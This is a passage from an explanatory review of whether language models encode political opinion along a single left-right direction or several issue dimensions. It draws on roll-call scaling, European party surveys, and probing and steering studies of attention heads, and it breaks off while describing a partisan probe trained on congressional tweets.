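# One left-right axis or many issue dimensions in language models' political representations

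## Dimensions of opinion and directions in a language model

A large language model learns to predict text by training on a very large body of writing, and it computes long lists of numbers as it processes and produces words. Some of those numbers vary with political leaning, and researchers can use them to predict how liberal or conservative a named politician is, or which side a passage takes. It is less clear whether a model represents all political issues on one left-right scale or represents taxation, abortion, foreign policy and identity separately.

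On a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), a voter who wants higher taxes on the rich and a ban on abortion is near −1 on taxes and near 1 on abortion, so her average is about 0. A voter with moderate views on both subjects also averages about 0. Separate economic and social scores would distinguish these two voters, but a single left-right score does not. In Echelon Insights' *Political Tribes 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,003 likely US voters, 66% wanted to raise taxes on people making more than $250,000 a year and 39% wanted abortion to be illegal in all or most circumstances. These figures add up to 105%, so at least one voter in twenty held both views. The polling firm also scored respondents on nine economic and nine cultural questions and classified 18% as economically liberal and culturally conservative.

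### Dimensions and constraint

A dimension of opinion is a scale that summarises a person's positions on many issues at once. Political scientists often start from a model with a single such scale, the one-factor model:

position of person *i* on issue *j* = loading of issue *j* × ideology of person *i* + remainder of person *i* on issue *j*

Each person has one number for ideology, and each issue has one number, the loading, that measures how closely positions on it follow ideology. The remainder is the part of a person's position on an issue that her ideology does not predict. The voter with the mixed views has an ideology of about 0, so the model predicts middling positions on both taxes and abortion, and the two remainders are the differences between her actual positions and those predictions.

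Some of the remainder reflects stable opinions rather than noise. In *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan (2018) fitted a version of this model to a survey in which US citizens answered the same policy questions in January and late February 2014. The repetition let them separate the part of the remainder that was stable between interviews from the part that changed. On immigration, for example, respondents held quite stable views that their other positions hardly predicted. *Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using British panel data, which come from repeated surveys of the same people. It concludes that citizens form meaningful opinions, but often in combinations that no ideology organises.

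Sometimes the remainders on several issues are correlated. People who oppose abortion more than their ideology predicts may also be more opposed to same-sex marriage than it predicts. A second dimension then captures this correlation, and each position becomes the sum of an economic score times its loading, a social score times its loading, and a smaller remainder. In the data of Lauderdale and colleagues, adding a second dimension raised the share of opinion variation that ideology explains from 14% to 24%.

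How well one dimension summarises political opinions depends on constraint, a term from Converse's *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964). Constraint is how well people's positions on one issue predict their positions on another across a population. In Converse's example, if a person opposes expanding Social Security, the US public pension system, one would guess that they also oppose nationalising private industries and steeply progressive income taxes. Researchers usually measure constraint as a correlation. If all positions have the same spread and the remainders are unrelated to one another, the one-factor model implies that the correlation between two issues is the product of their loadings. Two issues with loadings of 0.8 would correlate at 0.64, and two with loadings of 0.4 would correlate at 0.16.

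People's conversations with chatbots provide a recent example of weak constraint. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) scored the economic and social leanings that users expressed in three collections of chats and found correlations of 0.21 to 0.36 between the two. Even at 0.36, the economic score accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the social score (0.36 squared). These correlations are across conversations rather than people, so they are not directly comparable with survey figures.

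Constraint is a property of a population at a given time, and logic alone does not determine it. Converse pointed out that the American temperance movement, which by his day seemed a natural ally of the small-town Republican right, had formed important alliances with the urban left some eighty years earlier. He thought that most people adopt such combinations ready-made, in "packages". A language model learns from text in which these packages recur, which gives some reason to expect a common left-right component inside it, but not to expect that this is the only component.

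Converse also described a dynamic kind of constraint, in which changing one's mind on one issue causes a change on another. Opinions can be correlated without being constrained in this way. In *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, Coppock and Green (2020) experimentally changed people's attitudes on one issue and found little or no change on related issues, even among respondents whose opinions were already well correlated. Similarly, what researchers can predict from a language model's internal numbers may differ from what happens when they change those numbers. Here, "constraint" without an adjective means the correlational kind.

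### How researchers read and change a model's internal numbers

The models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes for a token at a given layer or component. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but suppose they had only two, and that a sentence in favour of taxing the rich produced (1, 2) and a sentence against it produced (4, 3).

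The residual stream is the vector that each layer reads from and adds to. For example, if it is (1, 1) and a layer adds (0, 1), the next layer receives (1, 2). Attention heads are parallel units within a layer that move information between tokens. In "Senator Warren said that she", a head might carry information about the name forward to "she". Each head has its own activation, and Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) studied the heads individually in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*. One of the models they studied, Llama-2-7b-chat, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in total.

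A direction is a vector in activation space along which some property varies. In the toy case, subtracting the vector for the sentence supporting the tax from the vector for the sentence opposing it gives the tax direction, (4, 3) − (1, 2) = (3, 1). In practice, researchers average over many pairs of sentences, because the two sentences in a single pair also differ in other ways.

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that predicts a property from an activation by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the products. With weights 3 and 1, the sentence for the tax scores 5 and the sentence against it scores 15, so a cut-off at 10 separates them. To find the weights, Kim and colleagues minimise the squared error on examples with known answers, plus a penalty on large weights that keeps the probe from fitting chance patterns in the sample. The trained weights are a direction.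 Kim and colleagues count a property as linearly represented if such a probe predicts it accurately and a more flexible, non-linear probe does no better. As an earlier success, they cite linear probes that recover a place's latitude and longitude from the activations for its name.

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two directions. It multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors, adds the results and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 if the directions coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. If the step from "abortion should be legal" to "abortion should be banned" is (1, 3), its cosine similarity with the tax direction (3, 1) is (3 + 3) ÷ 10, or 0.6.

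Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a cloud of points spreads out most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining spread, and so on. A cigar-shaped cloud has one large component and a pancake-shaped cloud has two. The method works on people as well as on activations. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) applied it to survey respondents' issue positions: the first component ran mainly from left to right, but the second held almost as much variation. (Each respondent had given only four positions, so the data are thin.)

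*Ideology as a Problem* (2026) ran PCA on the activations of two open models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, separately for texts on the economy and on globalisation. In every case, left, centre and right fell roughly in order along one dominant direction. This is good evidence of an ordering within each topic, but separate analyses can't show whether the two topics' orderings run along the same direction.

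Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs to change its output. Adding the tax direction (3, 1) to the activation (1, 2) gives (4, 3), the same activation that the sentence against the tax produced. A multiplier sets how much of the direction is added. Steering on one issue can also affect another, which is an example of spillover. If a probe for abortion has weights 1 and 3, adding the tax direction raises its score from 7 to 13. That increase of 6 is six-tenths of the 10 that adding the abortion direction would produce. The fraction equals the cosine similarity because the two directions have the same length.

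### Three hypotheses

These tools turn the question into one about geometry. The table shows the three main candidate answers in the two-number toy model.

| Hypothesis | Tax direction | Abortion direction | Cosine similarity | Effect on the abortion score of steering on tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One common direction | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | 1 | full |
| Separate directions for each issue domain | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | 0 | none |
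| A shared component plus issue-specific components | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | 0.6 | partial |

Studies that start from a single scale naturally suggest the common-direction hypothesis. Kim and colleagues trained their probes on only the first, liberal-conservative dimension of DW-NOMINATE, which scores members of the US Congress by their recorded votes. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, trained probes on 190,491 tweets by sitting members of Congress, found a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B, and shifted the model's output by removing or amplifying it. Such results show that a left-right direction exists and can be used, but not that it is the only one, because a probe trained on one score returns one direction whatever else the activations contain. Kim and colleagues leave finer-grained forms of ideology to future research.

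Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, argue for separate directions instead of a single left-right axis. They begin with France's National Front, which people commonly describe as far right although it supports left-leaning economic policies, according to the Political Compass website. Text about such a party puts the word "right" next to left-wing economics, and a model that learns from such text may confuse the two. Hu and colleagues therefore learned a left-right contrast separately in four domains: economic (equality versus market), diplomatic (globe versus nation), civil (liberty versus authority) and societal (progress versus tradition). They assumed that the domains do not overlap inside the model, so how close the resulting directions are to perpendicular must be measured.

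The remaining hypothesis splits each issue's direction in two:

direction of issue *j* = shared component + component specific to issue *j*

In the toy model, the tax direction (3, 1) is (2, 2) + (1, −1) and the abortion direction (1, 3) is (2, 2) + (−1, 1), so both share the vector (2, 2). This split has the same form as the one-factor model, with the shared component in place of ideology and the specific component in place of the remainder, but it describes vectors inside one language model rather than differences between people. A language model could in principle have fully separate directions for two issues even if every politician in its training data takes the same side on both.

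The other two hypotheses are also limiting cases of this split. If the issue-specific components are zero, only the common direction remains, and if the shared component is zero, the issues have no direction in common. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how large each component is.

### Politicians, texts and answers

Studies of a model's politics measure three different things, and results about one do not automatically carry over to the others.

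Some researchers study how a model arranges politicians and parties. Kim and colleagues gave their models prompts containing little more than a lawmaker's name and examined the activations. A model could arrange members of Congress along one direction because the members themselves differ mainly along one dimension, and still represent taxation and abortion separately when it processes an essay.

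Other researchers study how a model encodes a text's stance on an issue. Hu and colleagues used statements such as "The wealthy should be taxed at higher rates" and a counterpart that calls high taxes on the wealthy unfair, neither of which mentions a politician. Tam's tweets fall somewhere between the two objects of study, because a tweet reveals its author's party through its style and subject as well as its stance.

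A third group of studies measures the political positions of a model's own answers, which requires no access to activations. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) presented models with motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments and placed the models' votes and the parties' votes in the same two-dimensional space. Its axes are economic left-right and GAL-TAN, the scale from green, alternative and libertarian to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist. The models clustered in the centre-left and moderately on the green-alternative-libertarian side. A model could give such answers whether it had one internal political direction or several.

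A language model can also give a neutral answer when its internal state is not neutral. Hu and colleagues asked Mistral-7B about the statement that taxes on the rich should rise to provide for the poor, and steered the model to the political right. The most likely next word became "negative", but the last two layers changed it to "subject", probably the start of a reply that the question is subjective. The example covers only one statement in one model, but it is enough to show that this can happen.

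The number of directions matters in practice because Kim and colleagues propose using their probes to monitor and steer the political slant of a model's writing. Suppose a model leans left by one unit on economics and right by one unit on social questions. A monitor that measures only the common axis would report 0, as it would for a balanced model. Pushing the model one unit to the right along that axis to correct its economic lean would also double its social lean.

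Community Notes, a system on the social network X, attaches a note to a post when raters who usually disagree find the note helpful. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) argues that if the designers of such a system fix the number of dimensions at one, its output cannot show what that dimension leaves out, and more data of the same kind would not help. A probe trained to predict a single political score has the same limitation. Kim and colleagues also caution that a linear scale from US politics may work less well in countries where politics is less polarised.

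## How many dimensions politicians and parties need

Political scientists have estimated the number of dimensions in political conflict mainly from legislators' votes and from the positions that experts assign to parties. One dimension reproduces most votes in today's US Congress, but describing European party systems usually takes at least two. Researchers still disagree about whether members of Congress have one-dimensional preferences or whether two polarised parties only make their preferences look one-dimensional.

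### How votes become positions

A roll call is a vote in which a legislature records each member's choice. Roll-call scaling uses only these yeas and nays, not the text of the bills, to place members on a map. Everson, Valelly and colleagues (2016), in *NOMINATE and American Political Development*, explain the idea through a legislator who wants to spend $300 billion on defence. This is her ideal point, and she likes other budgets less the further they are from it in either direction. Suppose the budget will be $350 billion if a bill passes and $200 billion if it fails. The first outcome is $50 billion from her ideal point and the second is $100 billion away, so she will probably vote yea. The cut point lies halfway between the two outcomes, at $275 billion. The model predicts a yea from members whose ideal points are above it and a nay from those below.

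In practice a researcher knows the votes but not the ideal points or the positions of the outcomes, and has to work backwards. Take a legislature of three members that holds three votes:

| | Member A | Member B | Member C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote 1 | yea | nay | nay |
| Vote 2 | yea | yea | nay |
| Vote 3 | yea | nay | yea |

The order A, B, C reproduces vote 1 with a cut point between A and B, and vote 2 with a cut point between B and C. It can't reproduce vote 3, in which A and C vote together against B, who is between them. No other order works either, because each vote isolates a different member and a single cut can't isolate whoever is in the middle. Two dimensions are enough to reproduce all three votes, because the members can be placed at the corners of a triangle, where a straight line can separate any one of them from the other two.

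The alternative is to keep one dimension and treat vote 3 as an error. Legislators do sometimes vote out of character, so a scaling method needs to allow for mistakes. NOMINATE, which the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed in the 1980s, gives each vote a probability:

probability of a yea = Φ(β × [exp(−½ × distance to yea outcome²) − exp(−½ × distance to nay outcome²)])

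Φ is the cumulative normal function, which turns 0 into a probability of 0.5 and larger numbers into probabilities closer to 1. The constant β sets how closely votes follow distances. With β at 8, a member who is 0.2 from the yea outcome and 0.6 from the nay outcome votes yea with a probability of about 0.88. Maximum likelihood estimation then searches for the ideal points, outcome positions and β that make the recorded votes most probable. The estimation leaves out votes on which the minority was smaller than 2.5%, because they carry little information about members' positions.

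Voteview, which publishes the NOMINATE scores, gives an example in its *Description of NOMINATE Data* (2004). The fitted model matched 772 of Representative Callahan's 842 votes (494 yeas and 278 nays), or 92%, in the House elected in 1998.

Such percentages need a baseline. If 60 of 100 senators vote yea, guessing yea for every senator is right 60% of the time. Researchers therefore prefer the aggregate proportional reduction in error (APRE), which is the share of errors from guessing the majority side that a model removes across all votes. In this example, guessing the majority side produces 40 errors, so a model that makes 10 has removed three-quarters of them and scores 0.75.

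### The fading second dimension in Congress

DW-NOMINATE is the version of the method that Kim and colleagues used for their probes. The W stands for weighted, because each dimension has its own weight, and the D for dynamic, because a member's position can move in a straight line from one Congress to the next. Voteview puts the weight of the second dimension at about 0.3, against 1 for the first. A gap of 1 between two members on the second dimension affects their predicted votes about as much as a gap of 0.3 on the first.

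NOMINATE produces unlabeled dimensions, which researchers interpret by looking at where legislators fall and which votes divide them. For 1939 to 1998, Voteview's *Yearly W-NOMINATE Scores* describes the first dimension as a liberal-conservative one about government intervention in the economy, and the second as the conflict between North and South over civil rights. A southern Democrat of the 1950s might vote with northern Democrats on public works and against them on civil rights, and no single score would reproduce both votes well.

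In *Patterns of Congressional Voting*, Poole and Rosenthal (1990) scaled the whole voting record from 1789 to 1985 and found one predominant dimension and, in some periods, a significant but less important second one. The political scientists Brady and Volden later summarized this work as showing that a single dimension accounts for about three-quarters of members' votes.

The second dimension has since become much less important. Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014), in *Polarization and Ideology*, scaled roll-call votes in every Senate from 1945 to 2010 with one or more dimensions. The one-dimensional model's aggregate proportional reduction in error (APRE) rose towards its maximum of 1, and in recent Senates a second dimension barely improved the fit. Civil rights and abortion, which once lay outside the first dimension, now line up with it.

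This change may have occurred because members' opinions on different issues became more tightly linked, which would be constraint in Converse's sense, or simply because the two parties took opposite sides on more issues. NOMINATE's inventors have themselves described the first dimension as running from strong loyalty to one party to strong loyalty to the other.

### How polarisation can hide dimensions

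Party conflict can produce a single dimension even from unrelated views. Suppose a chamber has two equally large parties, and within each party, members' economic and social views are uncorrelated and each have a standard deviation of 1. The average members of the two parties are at (−2, −2) and (2, 2). Across the whole chamber, economic and social views correlate at 0.8. The variance is 9 along the line that joins the two party averages and 1 at right angles to it. A scaling method will find one long axis, even though a member's economic views don't help predict her social views once we know her party.

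Aldrich and colleagues tested this mechanism in 3,600 simulated legislatures. Each had 101 members in two parties, and the members' true preferences had between 1 and 20 dimensions. The parties' averages differed on at most four of these dimensions, by 0 to 7 standard deviations. Members voted on randomly generated proposals, and the researchers scaled 525 votes from each legislature with W-NOMINATE, a version of the method for a single Congress.

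When the parties did not differ, the one-dimensional model fitted as well as it does in the real Senate only if the true number of dimensions was between one and three. With a gap of 3 standard deviations between the parties, the results fell within the real Senate's range whether the true number was one, seven or fifteen. The researchers compare even the Senate of 1959–60, perhaps the least polarised since the Second World War, to a gap of 3 or 4.

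The simulated members had no leaders, committees or party whips, so polarised preferences were enough to produce the effect. Real parties probably add to it. Party leaders can block votes on bills that would split their own side, and Ringenberg argues in a student thesis, *Dimensionality in Congressional Voting*, that this agenda control further lowers the number of dimensions that votes reveal. The Confederate Congress of the American Civil War, by contrast, had no strong parties. Aldrich and colleagues cite work by Jeffery Jenkins showing that its votes lacked the stable, low-dimensional structure seen in the US Congress.

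If the gap between parties hides the other dimensions, scaling each party separately should reveal them. It did in the simulations, where how well one dimension fitted within a party depended on the true number of dimensions and hardly at all on the distance between the parties. Aldrich and colleagues then scaled each party separately in the real Senate. The fit of the one-dimensional model improved greatly for the whole chamber after the 1960s but changed little within either party. They conclude that the parties moved apart while the underlying conflict stayed about as complex.

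This second step is weaker than the first. Scaling one party discards the votes on which it was united, and the remaining votes may not be a fair sample of the issues. Each party would also look high-dimensional on its own if party explained all the structure in the votes and the rest were chance. Aldrich and colleagues acknowledge this problem but consider pure chance unlikely, because members keep quite consistent positions within their parties over time. They also compare the real Senate with simulated ones by eye, without a formal statistical test.

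Roberts, Smith and Haptonstahl (2016), in *The Dimensionality of Congressional Voting Reconsidered*, split the record by subject instead of by party. They scaled votes from both chambers from 1955 to 2008 separately for individual bills and policy areas. They used optimal classification, which looks for the positions that misclassify the fewest votes and does not need NOMINATE's formula for the probability of an error. Most major bills and policy areas needed more than one dimension, and the liberal-conservative dimension became more dominant as the researchers pooled more votes.

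Pooling could have this effect if each bill has its own secondary conflict. A farm bill may divide rural from urban members, and an energy bill may divide oil states from the rest. Each division matters for its own bill but is small in a record of several hundred votes, where only the division between the parties recurs throughout. Analyzing each bill separately risks finding too many dimensions, because an extra dimension can easily fit chance patterns when a bill has only a few votes. Crespin and Rohde (2010), in *Dimensions, issues, and bills*, used larger groups of votes from the 13 annual spending bills across eight Congresses and tested whether each subject put representatives in the same order. Their results also point to more dimensions than the pooled record suggests.

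### The case for one dimension

The one-dimensional model remains a very good summary of how members of Congress vote, and Aldrich and colleagues acknowledge that none of the simulations changes this. According to Everson and colleagues, the scores correlate so closely with rival scores that the debate over whether to use them has largely died down. McCarty (2016), in *In defense of DW-NOMINATE*, accepts many of the criticisms but argues that their practical consequences are often overstated, and that researchers can deal with almost all of them by applying the scores correctly.

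The scores measure more than party membership. They distinguish members of the same party, and they explain a significant part of the disagreement among Republicans over measures that a Republican administration proposed.

Good fit does not show what the dimension means, though. NOMINATE estimates each bill's position from members' votes on it, so its success rate does not measure how well it would predict votes on a new bill. In *Policy and the Structure of Roll Call Voting in the U.S. House*, de Marchi, Dorsey and Ensley tested their model on House votes from 2009 to 2014 that were not used to fit it. The bills' topics and the committees that handled them helped predict the votes, but members' ideology did not. The study covered only votes on final passage, so the result does not extend to amendments and procedural motions, which make up much of the record.

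The votes alone are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations of the first dimension. They will look one-dimensional if members' opinions on many issues follow one ideology, and much the same if members have unrelated opinions but vote with their party. A high DW-NOMINATE score is therefore reliable evidence that a member votes with the conservative side, but much weaker evidence of her personal views on any one issue.

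### Economics and culture in European party systems

In Europe, researchers often study parties rather than individual legislators, since European countries have more parties and those parties combine issues in more ways. The Chapel Hill Expert Survey asks specialists in each country's politics to rate its parties on numbered scales. *Machine Learning and Statistical Approaches to Measuring Similarity of Political Parties* (Boratyn, Brzyski and colleagues, 2023) calls it the leading survey of its kind. It began in 1999 with 14 West European countries and expanded its coverage over five more waves by 2019.

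The survey has separate scales for economics and culture. On the economic scale, parties on the left want government to play an active role through taxes, regulation and welfare, and parties on the right want it to play a smaller one. The cultural scale, called GAL-TAN, covers issues such as abortion, same-sex marriage and the role of tradition and authority. Hooghe, Marks and Wilson introduced it in *Does Left/Right Structure Party Positions on European Integration?* (2002) and found that a party's position on it predicted the party's stance on European integration better than its economic position did.

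Poland's Law and Justice party shows why the two scales are useful. In government from 2015 to 2023, it introduced a monthly child benefit and lowered the retirement age, and it has opposed abortion and same-sex marriage. Experts place it left of centre on economics and near the traditional end of GAL-TAN. Another Polish party, Confederation, is also culturally conservative but wants much lower taxes and less government spending. A general left-right scale puts both parties on the right and hides their disagreement about the welfare state.

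Boratyn and colleagues point out that expert surveys generally don't tell experts how to turn a party's policies into a number, so two experts may use the same scale differently. They also note that experts can be biased. An expert who thinks of a party as far right might also place it further right on economics than its policies justify, which would make the two scales look more alike than they are. But researchers usually find that expert surveys agree closely with other sources, such as surveys of voters, with party manifestos the main exception.

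Votes in the European Parliament offer a check that does not depend on expert opinion. Hix, Noury and Roland, in *Dimensions of Politics in the European Parliament* (2006), applied NOMINATE to its roll calls from 1979 to 2001. The main dimension was left-right, and a weaker second one partly reflected support for or opposition to European integration. A communist and a nationalist can be far apart on the first dimension and still vote together against giving the European Union more power.

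Some party systems may need more than two dimensions. In *Multidimensional political polarization in online social networks*, Peralta, Ramaciotti and colleagues (2024) report a principal component analysis of the 2019 Chapel Hill survey, in which four dimensions describe French parties' positions on 51 scales almost completely. They then used four of the survey's scales in their study: general left-right position, nationalism, attitude to European integration, and how much a party emphasises opposition to elites. They chose these scales for their relevance to French politics. Because the scales are not the principal components, the analysis is better evidence for the number of dimensions than for their names. The study also covers only ten parties, which can differ along nine dimensions at most, however many questions the experts answer.

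Peralta and colleagues placed 813 French members of parliament on the four scales according to who followed them on Twitter. The members they grouped as the liberal right and the nationalists overlapped on the left-right scale but occupied different regions on nationalism and opposition to elites, so a single left-right score would barely separate the two groups. This evidence is not fully independent of the expert survey, because the researchers used the parties' survey positions to turn the Twitter data into political positions.

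### Why the choice of politicians matters

The US Congress is a convenient source of data for training a probe. Its members are well known, so a language model's training data probably includes a lot about them, and *Realtime NOMINATE Ideology and Related Data* (Lewis, Poole and colleagues, 2026) provides scores for them, updated as Congress votes. But in a chamber like the one in the arithmetic above, where economic and social views correlate at 0.8, a probe that picked up only economic views, or only party, would still predict members' social views quite well.

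A party like Law and Justice would help distinguish a probe for economics from a probe for cultural issues, because the first should place it on the left and the second on the right. Few members of today's Congress have voting records that combine left-wing economics with right-wing cultural positions, so Congress is the population most likely to make a language model's political representations look one-dimensional, whatever their actual structure.

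## Probes trained on politicians' left-right scores

Several researchers have trained linear probes to predict politicians' left-right scores or party labels from a language model's activations. The probes are accurate for the US Congress and less accurate for the European Parliament. They are good evidence that several models contain a left-right direction, but they can't show that it is the only political direction.

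### Lawmakers' names and voting scores

Kim and colleagues wrote 552 prompts, one for each member of the 116th Congress (2019 to 2021) and one for the president. Each prompt asked for a statement by a named politician and supplied the start of the answer, such as "In 2019, Elizabeth Warren said that". The researchers recorded each attention head's activation at that point, a list of 128 numbers. For each head, they then used ridge regression, the penalised fit described earlier, to predict the politician's score on the first dimension of DW-NOMINATE from those numbers.

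They trained each probe on half of the lawmakers, tested it on the other half, and then swapped the halves. They measured accuracy by the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores, which is 1 if the probe ranks the lawmakers perfectly and about 0 if its order is random. They repeated this in three models with about 7 billion parameters each.

| Model | Layer of best head | Best linear probe | Best non-linear probe | Average of 32 best linear probes | Same 32 probes on news outlets |
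|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 15 | 0.854 | 0.855 | 0.870 | 0.798 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 16 | 0.846 | 0.838 | 0.864 | 0.764 |
| Vicuna-7b | 24 | 0.861 | 0.872 | 0.885 | 0.720 |

Many of the accurate heads were in the middle layers, from about the 10th to the 20th of 32, although Vicuna's two best were in layers 24 and 22. Non-linear probes did no better overall, so the result meets the researchers' definition of a linear representation. Vicuna is a further-trained version of Llama 2, so the three models are not independent cases. However, Kim and colleagues also replicated the result in Gemma-2-2b, a smaller model from a different family.

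The best of 1,024 heads could correlate with the scores by chance. To check this, the researchers shuffled the scores among the lawmakers and fitted the probes again, and the correlation fell to about 0.15. They also replaced each score with the sine of ten times the score, a fixed rule that destroys the left-right order, and the best probes reached only about 0.55. Linear probes on these heads therefore don't predict just any label well.

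Party accounts for much of the accuracy. Suppose that the two parties are equally large and that every Democrat scores to the left of every Republican, which is close to the truth for recent Congresses. A probe that separated the parties perfectly but ordered the members of each party at random would already reach a rank correlation of 0.75. If the probe is equally accurate within both parties, the general formula is:

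overall rank correlation = 0.75 + 0.25 × rank correlation within each party

The best Llama 2 head, whose overall correlation is 0.854, would then have a correlation of about 0.42 within each party. This estimate is rough, because a probe that misclassified some Democrats as Republicans would need a higher correlation within parties to reach the same overall correlation. But it suggests that the probe distinguishes moderates from hardliners in the same party much less well than the overall correlation implies.

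Kim and colleagues trained probes on only the first dimension of DW-NOMINATE. In their conference slides, they justify this choice by citing a finding that the first dimension explains 83% of the variation in congressional voting. That is a good reason to summarise members' votes with one number, but it is not evidence of how many political directions a language model has.

### News outlets, essays and foreign parties

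The prompts contain little except a name, and the scores are probably in the models' training data, so a probe might pick up only memorised scores. Kim and colleagues tested this by applying the probes, without retraining them, to 400 popular US news outlets, using prompts of the same form with an outlet's name in place of the lawmaker's. They compared the probes' predictions with scores from Ad Fontes Media, a company whose panels of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning analysts rate articles together. The correlations were between 0.72 and 0.80, as the table shows.

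Kim and colleagues also ran the probes on essays, one token at a time. In an essay on abortion written by Mistral, one probe scored a phrase about a woman's right to make decisions about her own body as liberal, and a phrase calling abortion the termination of a human life as conservative. The same probe's scores were similarly sensible in an essay on immigration. This suggests that stances on both issues vary partly along one common direction. But these are selected examples, and the researchers leave a systematic evaluation to future work.

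The appendix tests the Llama 2 probes on 411 political parties abroad, using the Manifesto Project's left-right scores. The correlation dropped to 0.53. It was about 0.92 in New Zealand and Australia, 0.88 in Canada and 0.85 in the United Kingdom, but weak in some other countries and negative in a few. The national figures are imprecise because each country has few parties, and names such as "Labour" and "Conservative" may make parties easier to place in the English-speaking countries. The Manifesto Project's scale may also explain part of the drop, since scores based on manifestos often differ from other measures of party positions.

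If a left-right direction works for New Zealand's parties but fails in other countries, the model could know little about those countries' parties, or the parties could combine economic and cultural positions differently from American ones. Scores for individual parties would help distinguish these explanations. Near-random placement of little-known parties would suggest that the model lacks knowledge, while consistent errors on parties like Law and Justice, which is left of centre on economics and conservative on culture, would suggest that the problem is using a single scale.

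### Steering with the lawmakers' direction

Kim and colleagues next used the probes' weights to steer the models. At every token a model wrote, they multiplied each steered head's direction by a strength between −30 (left) and 30 (right) and added the result to the head's activation. They asked for statements on nine subjects: immigration, abortion, guns, climate change, free speech, rules for social media, trust in science, LGBTQ+ rights and same-sex marriage. Varying the strength and the number of heads produced 1,134 essays. GPT-4o rated the political ideology of each essay's writer on a seven-point scale, and its ratings agreed closely with those of ten human annotators on 21 of the essays.

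Steering shifted the essays' slant in the intended direction. When the researchers steered 64 or more heads, the correlation between steering strength and rated slant was 0.61 in Llama 2, 0.40 in Mistral and 0.38 in Vicuna. Strengths beyond 30 in either direction mostly produced incoherent text.

The study breaks down results by issue only for this experiment. The correlation was positive for all nine subjects, highest for immigration and abortion, and lower for free speech and trust in science. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because people take a wider range of positions on immigration and abortion. Another possibility is that steering has less effect on free speech because its direction may be further from the common left-right direction. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because Kim and colleagues used one direction for every subject and didn't estimate one for free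 speech alone.

Taxes and welfare are missing from the list, but a smaller test covered a labour dispute. The researchers gave Llama 2 a neutral description of the 2023 United Auto Workers strike, which happened after the model's training data ended. Steering to the left produced praise for the union's fight for workers' rights, and steering to the right produced a sentence calling the strike unnecessary. Across 21 essays, the correlation between steering strength and political slant was 0.47. Adding a direction learned from lawmakers' overall scores can therefore affect text about labour as well as abortion.

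The ratings may overstate how much the models' positions changed, because GPT-4o judged the writer's overall ideology and not the writer's stance on the subject. In one example, Llama 2 was steered to the right and wrote that people should be able to marry whomever they choose regardless of gender, and then that marriage should be between a man and a woman. A rater would probably call the writer conservative because the text appeals to the Bible, but it takes both positions on same-sex marriage. Essays on a 2024 nuclear energy law supported the law whether the model was steered left or right, and only the reasons changed.

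The steering experiments also show that how well a head predicts lawmakers' scores is a poor guide to how much it affects the model's essays. One head in layer 26 of Llama 2 predicted the scores with a correlation of 0.84, almost as high as the best head's. But steering only heads in layers 22 and above didn't change the essays' slant (the correlation was −0.02), while steering heads in earlier layers did (0.54).

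### The same heads for Congress and the European Parliament

*Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Nourji, 2026), a student thesis at Brown University, extended the method to the European Parliament. It covered Llama 2, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion). Nourji trained new probes on Hix, Noury and Roland's left-right scores for 695 members of the European Parliament who served between 1999 and 2004 and, separately, on scores for the 116th Congress.

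| Best head's rank correlation | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116th Congress | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| European Parliament, 1999–2004 | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |
| US names in a name-reversal task | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |

Probes for three Congresses from the same years as the European data did nearly as well as those for the 116th, so the data's age doesn't explain the lower European figures. The models' training data may contain less English text about European legislators. Nourji also mentions that the European left-right scale may align imperfectly with the American one, but a difference in direction alone would not lower accuracy, because a newly trained probe can find any direction that the activations contain.

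The last row of the table comes from a control in which the model only had to reverse the letters of a US politician's name. The probes still predicted the politicians' scores quite well, even though the task has nothing to do with politics. A familiar name therefore seems to evoke political associations whatever the task, and much of the probes' accuracy may come from what the model associates with individual politicians, including their party.

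Nourji then ranked all the heads in each model by how accurately they predicted the scores of US politicians and, separately, of European politicians, and correlated the two rankings. The correlations were 0.85, 0.92 and 0.88 in the three models. Rankings from the name-reversal task correlated with the political ones at only 0.48 to 0.62. Nourji concludes that the models use partly the same structure to represent ideology in both legislatures.

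Similar rankings show that the same heads contain political information about both groups, but not that the information lies along the same direction within each head. Suppose a head's activation has two numbers, with American left-right position in the first and European left-right position in the second. A probe for Congress would have weights (1, 0) and a probe for the European Parliament would have weights (0, 1). Both probes would be accurate, so the head would be near the top of both rankings, but the cosine similarity of their directions would be 0. Activations in real heads have 128 numbers, which leaves plenty of room for separate directions.

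The rankings could also be similar because some heads carry many kinds of information about a named person, from party to nationality. A more direct test would compare the weights of the American and European probes within each head, or apply the American probe to European politicians without retraining it. Kim and colleagues ran the second test with parties, and their correlation of 0.53 is better evidence of a partly shared direction than the similar rankings.

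### A partisan direction from tweets

Tam trained probes on politicians' tweets instead of their names. The 190,491 tweets date from September 2016 to February 2023, and each is labeled with its author's party. At every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, she trained a logistic regression, a linear probe for a yes-or-no label, on the residual stream at the last token of each tweet.

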